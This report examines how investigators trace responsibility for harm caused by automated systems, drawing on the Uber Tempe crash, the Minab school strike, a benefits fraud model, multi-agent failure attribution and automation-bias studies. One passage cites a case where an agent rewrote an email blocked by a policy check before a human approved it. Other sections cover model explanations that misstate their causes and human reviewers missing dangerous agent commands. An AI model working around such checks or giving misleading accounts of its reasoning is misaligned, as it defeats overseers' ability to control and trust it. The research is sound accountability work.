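Most of this evidence came from Uber. The NTSB compared it with data from the Volvo's own recorders, which matched on the car's movements but could not confirm how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian. Because of a communication delay, the investigators could not determine whether the car had started to slow before the operator took the wheel. After returning to the site at the same hour of night, they warned that the dashboard video made the road look darker than it was. An inquiry that relied on the video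 alone might have concluded that nobody could have seen Herzberg in time.

Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber had a similar interest when, according to Fortune, it told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

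### What the board found and what prosecutors did

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because of distraction by a personal phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to protect against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department as contributing factors.

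Uber's part in the crash was larger than the word "contributing" might suggest. Fortune reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, and that its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The remaining operator had driven this route in automated mode 73 times and had received a performance award the previous quarter, so nobody at Uber appears to have noticed or acted on any habit of looking away. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Still, operators are told to watch the road, and it is hard to blame the car's design for a phone on the console.

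The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety culture, the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case, found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. But a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

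Prosecutors might have cleared Uber even if they'd had the full report, since a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime. But they made their decision about the company eight months before the fullest account of its conduct appeared. A benefits office could easily do the same by settling the question of the managers' conduct before it has the workload data.

### How much of the chain survives

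The investigators in Tempe could trace the failure from the operator at the wheel back to decisions about staffing and software. Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a record supports this kind of tracing. Each relevant action has a chain of responsibility that runs from the party that carried it out back to the party that set it in motion. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties recovered per action, counting back from the one that carried it out and stopping at the first gap.

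Suppose the record of the stoppage covers four actions but leaves out the fraud team's manager, who set up the screening and assigned the work to user 17.

| Action | Full chain | Parties recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Match W-208 to the claim | Matching service, data team | 2 of 2 |
| Flag the claim | Fraud model, case system, fraud manager | 1 of 3 |
| Confirm the flag | User 17, fraud manager | 1 of 2 |
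| Stop payments | Payment system, user 17, fraud manager | 2 of 3 |

The auditor can recover only one chain in full:

attribution completeness = 1/4 = 0.25

attribution chain depth = (2 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.5

A perfect record would have a depth of 10/4, or 2.5. Adding one fact, that the fraud manager assigned the work to user 17, completes the chains for confirming the flag and stopping payments, which raises completeness to 0.75 and depth to 2. Only the chain behind the flag is still incomplete, because the record leaves out the case system and the manager who set up the screening.

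Depth means little on its own, because a depth of 1.5 would be excellent if most actions had a single party behind them. Completeness treats a chain with one missing party the same as a chain with nothing recovered. Both measures also require someone to know the full chain already, which is often what investigators in a real inquiry are trying to establish. The office could avoid this problem by running a few test claims whose history it knows and checking how much of that history the log preserves.

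Joint decisions pose a more basic problem. The fraud model influenced user 17 but never gave an order, so it does not appear in the chain for confirming the flag. A record could score perfectly on both measures and still leave out the flag's effect on the caseworker. Nian and colleagues recognise this and say that when several parties produce an outcome together, the auditor has to recover a network of who influenced whom, but they give no formula for the network version. Until there is one, the two scores are best used to check whether the log is missing the people behind the immediate actors.

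### The Minab strike

Outsiders have no record to examine for the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School for girls in Minab, southern Iran. The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, cites an Iranian state media toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

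US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a military platform built by Palantir. According to a Pentagon official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and generated plans of attack. These details do not establish what Maven did with the school.

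According to O'Connor's summary, press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that a preliminary military inquiry traced the strike's coordinates to old data.

AI's role is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on sources who blame people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new images. Without one, reviewers who had only the old data would have had little reason to doubt the target. People and AI could both have contributed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties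 often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike on a school in Iran. The inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members who were involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The findings reached US Central Command, which oversees US forces in the region, in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By then The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had published an Associated Press reconstruction, in which a US official said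 the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

Delay alone proves little, since the NTSB took 20 months to investigate a single car crash. But the NTSB was independent of Uber and published its evidence. Here the military holds the records and is investigating itself, and the public has learned about the inquiry mainly from unnamed officials. Some secrecy is legitimate in a war, but the Pentagon could still have frozen the target file in March and given Congress a hash of it. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents and would let a later reviewer check that nobody had changed the file since.

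A few records would settle most of the dispute. The history of the target file would show when analysts last checked the site and how old their images were. Maven's inputs and outputs for that location would show whether the software proposed the target, ranked it, or only passed on coordinates that people had already approved. If the screen displayed the age of the data, the reviewers had a reason to hesitate. If it did not, the inquiry would turn to whoever designed it. The log of warnings would have to include who sent each one, when, and whether anyone with the authority to remove the target had opened it. Investigators could test the claim of over-reliance on AI against approval times, the number of targets each reviewer handled, any requests for newer images, and the orders that set the pace of the strikes.

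## Testing whether the model was at fault

Once investigators have the model's version, inputs and outputs, they can test the model. A wrong output doesn't prove that the model was at fault. The flag on an eligible claimant may come from a defect that also affects similar claims, or it may be one of the errors that the provider told the office to expect. The model may also have responded correctly to wrong data. Investigators usually look to the provider if there was a defect, to whoever accepted the error rate if the error was expected, and to whoever supplied the data or should have checked it if the data was wrong.

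### Comparing the error with other cases

To look for a defect, investigators collect claims that resemble the disputed one, establish which claimants were eligible, and count the wrong flags. Suppose the claimant had recently moved house, and the provider's documentation gives a rate of one wrong flag in 20. Investigators draw 200 flags at random from people who moved in the past year and 200 from everyone else, and find 30 wrong flags among the movers and 9 among the others. At the documented rate, each group would have about 10. Chance alone would produce 30 or more in fewer than one in a million samples, so the model almost certainly has a defect that affects people who have recently moved.

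The model could have this defect and still match its documentation. If movers account for one flag in 20, the overall rate of wrong flags is still about 5%. Investigators therefore need the rate for comparable cases as well as the overall rate. They should choose the comparison before looking at the results, because somebody who tries 50 ways of grouping claimants will probably, by chance, find a group that looks badly treated. They also have to draw the flags at random rather than from complaints.

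If the rate on comparable claims matches the documented one, the error looks like one the office agreed to accept. But the two rates have to measure the same thing. Suppose the office receives 10,000 eligible claims and 125 fraudulent ones. The model wrongly flags 100 of the eligible claims (1%) and correctly flags 100 of the fraudulent ones (80%). A provider could truthfully advertise that the model is right about nearly 99% of claims, although half of its flags are wrong.

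A match with the documented rate also doesn't show that this error was unavoidable. Even a rare mistake may have a specific cause that somebody could fix, and finding it requires a replay.

### Replaying the decision

In a replay, investigators run the recorded model again, first on the original file and then on altered versions of it.

1. Restore the version of the model that produced the flag, along with its settings, including its instructions and any random seed.
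2. Supply the documents that the system retrieved at the time. If it searches again, it may find newer guidance.
3. Run the unchanged file and compare the result with the log. If they differ, find out why before altering anything.
4. Change one input, leave everything else alone, and run the file again.
5. Restore that input and move on to the next.

Suppose investigators do this with claim 4471, where the wage record W-208 belonged to another person with the same name.

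| File | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, with W-208 and its mismatched date of birth | 0.81 |
| W-208 removed | 0.12 |
| W-208 kept, date of birth edited to match the claimant's | 0.81 |

The score falls sharply without W-208, so the wage record produced the flag. The matching service is partly at fault for supplying the wrong data. But the score is the same whether or not the dates of birth match, so the model did not account for a contradiction in its input. A sound model would arguably have given the claim a lower score, so the model is partly at fault too.

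Changing one input at a time can miss a cause. If the file held two wrong wage records and each was enough to trigger the flag, removing only one would leave the flag in place, and investigators would wrongly rule out both. They should also remove suspect inputs together.

A replay can also look reliable when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of 24 simulated tasks partway through and restored identical copies. The tasks used software tools that failed at random. At a failure rate of 5%, the restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 tasks, and at 20%, they differed in 20. Yet the copies of each task always matched one another. The saved state had left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail, and restoring that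 position removed every discrepancy.

An investigator who checked only that five replays agreed with each other would have trusted all of them. Investigators need to compare replays with the original log, including the intermediate steps, because the final scores matched even when the steps did not. The experiment didn't include a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change a real model's decisions.

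### When the model doesn't repeat itself

A fraud model that computes a score will normally give the same file the same score. If the office instead used a hosted language model, one that runs on the provider's servers, to read each file and decide whether to flag it, the answer could vary because such models usually choose each word partly at random. The answer can vary even with that randomness switched off. The server processes many customers' requests together, and the grouping affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally that difference changes which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and everything after that word may change too.

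*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed system for auditing groups of AI agents, therefore requires fixed model weights and replays that run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Customers of a hosted model can rarely arrange this, but they can instead run the file many times and report how often the flag appears.

Suppose a model wrongly flags a claimant's file that contains an outdated address. The flag recurs in 88 of 100 runs on the original file and in 6 of 100 after investigators correct the address. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 72 and 88 percentage points. If the replays are faithful, this is strong evidence that the address made a difference, and at least 93% of the wrong flags on the original file (82 of 88) would not have appeared with the correct address.

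The replay does not show that the address was the only cause, since correcting some other entry might have had the same effect. The model may still be at fault, because a sound model might not treat an old address as a sign of fraud, and the replay can't determine whether it should. Nor can it identify who was responsible for the old address. The claimant may have reported the move months earlier to an office that never updated the file. Payments stopped only because a caseworker confirmed the flag, and replaying the model can't reproduce that decision.

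To make the frequencies more trustworthy, investigators can alternate between the original and the corrected file, so that an update during the test affects both. They can also make a control edit, such as correcting a misspelt street name in an unrelated document. If this edit also lowers the number of flags, the model may be reacting to any change in the file, and the result for the address is much weaker evidence.

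### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the language model why it flagged the claim would be much quicker, but its answer is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the flag.

Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise, gave models the same false claim, word for word, either as the model's own earlier thought or as something from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. An explanation that discussed only the claim's merits would therefore leave out the effect of its apparent source.

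In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained two small models to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. The models scored between 99.7% and 100%. In nearly all the logs, however, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the faulty step. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after that step, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The models had learned to rely on where the text stopped, which was not apparent from their original scores.

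A model's answer can also omit information present inside it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained simple classifiers to identify a faulty step from a model's internal activity. For one small model, the classifier identified the step in 48% of the shorter logs, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14%. This is indirect evidence about explanations, and the classifier may have picked up information that the model never used.

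A model's explanation can still be useful. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, found that models located errors more accurately when the prompt asked them to reason, so writing out reasons can affect the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tests which steps of a model's reasoning matter by resampling the reasoning. An inquiry can likewise test an explanation instead of trusting it. If the model gives the address as its reason, investigators can correct the address and replay the file. If the flag keeps coming back, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

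### Chains of agents with a human approval

Replay becomes harder when several AI agents handle a claim. Suppose one agent reads the file and mistakes last year's earnings for this year's. Another repeats the mistake in a summary, a caseworker approves the summary, and a third agent stops the payments.

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it, with all the earlier steps unchanged, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest:

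decisive step = the smallest t for which the original run fails and the run corrected at step t succeeds

Under this rule, the decisive step is the first agent's misreading. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead place the decisive step where a later participant missed the error, if that participant had the job of catching it. On the same log, that step is the caseworker's approval.

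More evidence could not settle which of them is right, because they agree on what happened and disagree only about whom to name. Chen and colleagues wrote their rule for software components. Applying it to people would mean blaming whoever had the job of checking, even if the summary contained nothing they could have checked. An inquiry should report both steps.

The caseworker's approval also interrupts the replay. Investigators can correct the first agent's reading and see what summary the caseworker would have received, but they can't replay the caseworker's decision. They can still withhold the approval and run the last agent. If payments stop anyway, the approval didn't control whether they stopped. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a review can record a rejection without preventing the action.

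The events before an approval also matter. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocked an agent's email, the agent rewrote it, and a human approved the new version. Nobody could tell from a log that contained only the approved email whether the agent had complied with the policy or worked around it.

Du and Chen's method counts human supervisors as parties in the chain and lets investigators test the effect of a required action that nobody took. For example, they can ask what would have happened if someone had given an order to halt. But the method covers only influence that passes through the recorded channel, so it would miss a manager telling caseworkers in the corridor to clear the backlog by noon.

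### How well software finds the faulty step

Reading such chains by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When, and three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The researchers then tested whether language models could do the same job, known as automated failure attribution. Showing the model the whole log worked best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

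Results from late 2026 are much better. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) rearranges the log so that the model can follow information from one agent to the next. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps depended on which, then traces how each suspected error spread.

| Study and model | Failures tested | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
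| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, 184 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | Who&When, 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, 1,140 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Much of the progress comes from the models themselves. Zheng and colleagues found the right step in 51% of the shorter Who&When logs they tested and 36% of the longer ones simply by asking Claude Opus 5. Length is still a serious problem. The logs in LongRCA average 156 steps, and predictions there fall within five steps of the right one only 36% of the time. The comparison with Who&When isn't quite fair, because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task in Who&When but not in LongRCA.

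Deng and colleagues also report 80% accuracy in identifying the faulty step on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators made 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the cases where the run then failed. This has the advantage that the true cause is known. But Xu and Gao found that a simple classifier reading each step in isolation identified the faulty one in 95% to 100% of cases from two of the dataset's agent systems. Inserted errors can evidently leave marks that natural ones lack, so high scores on this dataset call for caution.

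Part of the remaining error may reflect real disagreement among experts. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by only one. If experts differ this much, the choice of a single "correct" step will sometimes be a convention.

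Better records also help identify the faulty step. When Chen and colleagues gave an AI investigator each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, along with details of the system's design, the investigator's accuracy at this task rose from 17% to 30%. Letting it rerun the system to test its hypotheses raised the figure to 33%.

A tool that names the wrong step about half the time can suggest where to look in one claimant's case, but its answer should not go into a finding without a replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that labeling a finished log by reading it can't establish whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. The tools are more useful for finding patterns across cases. In the original study, every method correctly identified which of one system's agents made decisive errors most often, even though each method was often wrong about individual cases. An office could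 use that result to decide which agent to repair first.

### Causes further upstream

Finding a defect in the model does not explain how it arose. Jarmak's review of research and practice on coding agents found that many apparent model failures began elsewhere in the system, and the same is likely true in a benefits office.

The fault may lie in the training data. Suppose the provider trained the fraud model on the office's past decisions, and caseworkers used to confirm flags on frequent movers without checking them. The model would then learn to associate moving house with fraud. Staff can test this by re-examining a random sample of the old decisions about frequent movers. If many were wrong, the provider can retrain the model on corrected decisions and run the disputed file again. If the flag disappears, the fault belongs partly to the office that supplied the decisions and partly to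 the provider that used them unchecked.

The office can more easily detect an unannounced update if it runs the same 500 old claims through the model every week. If the model usually flags about 20 of them and then flags 45, something has changed on the provider's side, even if the version name in the log is the same. With a hosted language model, the office needs several runs a week to know how much the count normally varies. To show that the update caused a particular wrong flag, the office also needs the old version, so the contract should require the provider to keep old versions and give notice of changes.

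The deployer may also have chosen the threshold, the score above which the system flags a claim. Suppose the provider recommended 0.85 and the managers set 0.75 to catch more fraud. Claim 4471 scored 0.81, so it was flagged only because of the managers' choice. Investigators can establish this from the recorded score without rerunning the model. They can then count how many more frauds the lower threshold caught and how many more eligible claimants it flagged, and ask whether the managers ever made that comparison. The lower threshold also sent more flags to the same caseworkers, which left them less time to catch the wrong ones.

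## Testing whether the reviewer could have caught the error

Investigators can replay a model, but they can't repeat the original human review of claim 4471, because User 17, the caseworker who confirmed the flag, now knows that the claimant was eligible. Other people who see the file for the first time can help to establish whether a competent reviewer with the same screen, time, training and authority would have caught the error.

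The standard for a competent caseworker is lower than for an expert with plenty of time, but it may be higher than the office average, since a whole team can get into the habit of confirming flags without reading them. Whether competent caseworkers would have caught the error is also a matter of degree. User 17 has something to explain if eight in ten would have caught it, but if only two in ten would have, blaming user 17 mostly punishes bad luck.

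### Experiments on following wrong advice

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, credit the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues with naming it and dividing it into errors of commission and errors of omission. Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both in the 1990s. A caseworker makes an error of commission by confirming a wrong flag, and an error of omission by paying a fraudulent claim because the model did not flag it.

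In the best-known medical experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each image looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
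|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even a very experienced radiologist would have missed one of these errors slightly more often than not. The figures don't apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated. If a real system were wrong 30% of the time, radiologists would presumably stop trusting it.

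Errors of omission can be just as common. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also spent less time looking at these cases. So when a reviewer overlooks something, the AI may have led them to do so.

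Military cadets resisted wrong AI advice much better than the public did. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where anyone could verify the answer from the picture, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

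Military training may explain the gap, but this comparison can't prove it, because the groups differed in other ways and the public took the test three years earlier. The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when told their adviser had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

Training in AI did not protect physicians in Pakistan from errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half the physicians,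 the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, an adjusted gap of 14 points. Because only half of the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

Advice is harder to resist when it seems to come with evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians a language model that cited its sources. Their overall accuracy on dermatology questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the model in the cited sources, and in only 8 of 23 where a source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support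 themselves, so other differences between the cases may have contributed to the difference. Still, the flag on claim 4471 also came with apparent support, an earnings total of £1,940.

The lowest catch rate comes from people approving the actions of AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed these requests. For each tester, one request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in human review looking poor because it published the results to explain why it was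 making the automated check the default.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the approval screen affects whether people catch unsafe requests. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw an ordinary prompt, describing only the next step, approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Another version of the screen contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, and people who saw it approved 24.2%. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance, but the fall from 55.0% to 32.5% suggests that how careful a reviewer appears could depend on what the screen shows.

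### What makes the rates differ

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts changed a correct assessment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 cases with AI support, or about 7%. The percentages in this research measure different things, so this figure doesn't show that the pathologists did far better than the radiologists.

| Study | Errors | Counted as a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 54.5% | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion |
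| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 3.9% | Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | About 7% | All assessments with AI support |
| Chanda and colleagues | 35.4% | Cases where the physician was right at first and the model wrong |
| Anthropic | 86.4% | Dangerous commands |

To judge whether user 17 could have caught a wrong flag, an investigator needs to know what share of the wrong flags user 17 missed. Missed errors as a share of all flags will look reassuringly low if the model is usually right, even if user 17 catches none of them.

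Real differences remain, partly because disagreeing takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure when they rejected a wrong one made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The benefits office's rules for clearing a flag also make disagreeing with the AI more work.

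*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people also defer more when an output is hard to check. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy, but can otherwise increase it.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects reviewers from automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of brain scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when false AI findings were marked on the scans. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. But Roy and colleagues cite an older study in which mammography software slightly raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers and lowered that of the six most discriminating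 by 14.5 percentage points. An inquiry therefore can't assume that a senior caseworker should have been immune to automation bias.

A good track record makes a model's remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Fatigue also makes errors harder to catch. Software staff interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on review because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. Time pressure can also make errors larger. The pathologists followed wrong advice about as often when rushed, but their estimates were further from the truth.

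### Green's case against relying on reviewers

If trained people miss so many errors, a law that requires a human to review each output may protect nobody. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Others go further, such as a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions based on facial recognition. Green argues that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably do what these policies require.

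The policies could therefore do harm as well as fail to help. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Scrutiny then eases, and the algorithm stays unchanged. On this account, a rule meant to protect the public creates a moral crumple zone, because when somebody is hurt, the agency and its supplier can blame the junior employee who approved the output.

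Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed form of review works. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable. The agency would then publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until it had passed a democratic public review. Green does not want governments to abandon either algorithms or human review.

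The research may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real job. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who did not. This suggests the physicians weren't simply copying the assessment, but the trial can't show what they would have done with wrong advice.

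Given these results and the cadets', "people can't do it" is too strong as a general claim. But the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were also experts doing familiar work. And if error rates vary this much, an agency can't know whether its own reviewers can catch errors until it tests them, as Green wants.

A weak check is still better than none, as long as the reviewers' presence changes nothing else. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 eligible claimants and caseworkers catch 30 of the errors. Thirty people keep payments they would otherwise have lost. But if managers lower the threshold for flagging claimants because they expect reviewers to catch the mistakes, and wrong flags rise to 200, caseworkers who still catch 30% will miss 140. That is 40 more claimants harmed than under the old threshold with no reviewers.

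A weakness of Green's proposal is that approval comes before the agency starts using the algorithm, when reviewers are fresh and know that people are watching. The fall from 17% to 5% within single sessions of Anthropic's experiment suggests that evidence gathered then could quickly go out of date, so an agency would have to repeat its tests after adoption.

### Comparing the time available with the time needed

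The first test an inquiry can run needs little more than the workload records. In an office that assigns 400 files per eight-hour shift, each file gets 72 seconds, even if nobody takes a break:

time available = (8 × 3,600 seconds) / 400 = 72 seconds

Investigators find the time needed by asking several competent caseworkers to check a sample of files properly, without a target, and timing them. Suppose this takes three minutes per file. A caseworker could then check 160 files properly in a shift, and would have to pass the other 240 with little or no checking. Whoever set the workload caused that shortfall, however diligent the caseworker is.

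An average can be unfair to managers, though, because files differ. If 300 of the 400 are simple and take 30 seconds each, the caseworker can spend more than three minutes on each of the other 100. The shortage of time then excuses a missed error only if the caseworker couldn't have known that the file was a difficult one.

The office that handled claim 4471 allowed two minutes per flag, and user 17 spent 95 seconds. If colleagues need 15 seconds to open a wage record and compare the dates of birth, user 17 had time to do it. But the calculation should include the time needed to act on the result. If the justification and the supervisor's signature take six minutes, clearing one flag takes the time allowed for three. A caseworker who cleared 30 flags would spend three hours of a seven-hour shift on the paperwork.

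*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work is more complex. Either pattern may mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention or that they have become more skilled, and timing data doesn't show which.

### Planting known errors

To find out whether quick reviewers are skilled or inattentive, the office can plant errors and count how many they catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions periodic tests of employees and "reliance drills" as ways to monitor over-reliance on AI.

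For claim 4471, the office would take closed files whose claimants it has established were eligible. It would add a wage record with the right name but the wrong date of birth, attach a flag, and send the files through the normal queue. The payment system must ignore any decision on these files so that no real claimant loses money. The queue also needs correct flags, because a caseworker who cleared every flag would catch every planted error.

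Suppose the caseworkers catch 15 of 50. The catch rate is 30%, and the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the catch rate (0.30), n is the number of planted errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Even the top of the interval is below half, so most caseworkers in this office would probably have missed an error of this kind. The formula treats the 50 results as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if a few people supplied most of them.

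User 17's result is easier to interpret when compared with the results of colleagues who have the same workload. If user 17 caught 15 of 50 errors (30%) and the colleagues caught 160 of 200 (80%), the difference is far too large to be due to chance. If the colleagues caught 60 of 200, also 30%, user 17 did as well as they did. The office can then change one condition at a time. If the catch rate rises from 30% to 75% when the date of birth appears beside the earnings total, the same people were able to recognise the error, but the old screen made it hard to see.

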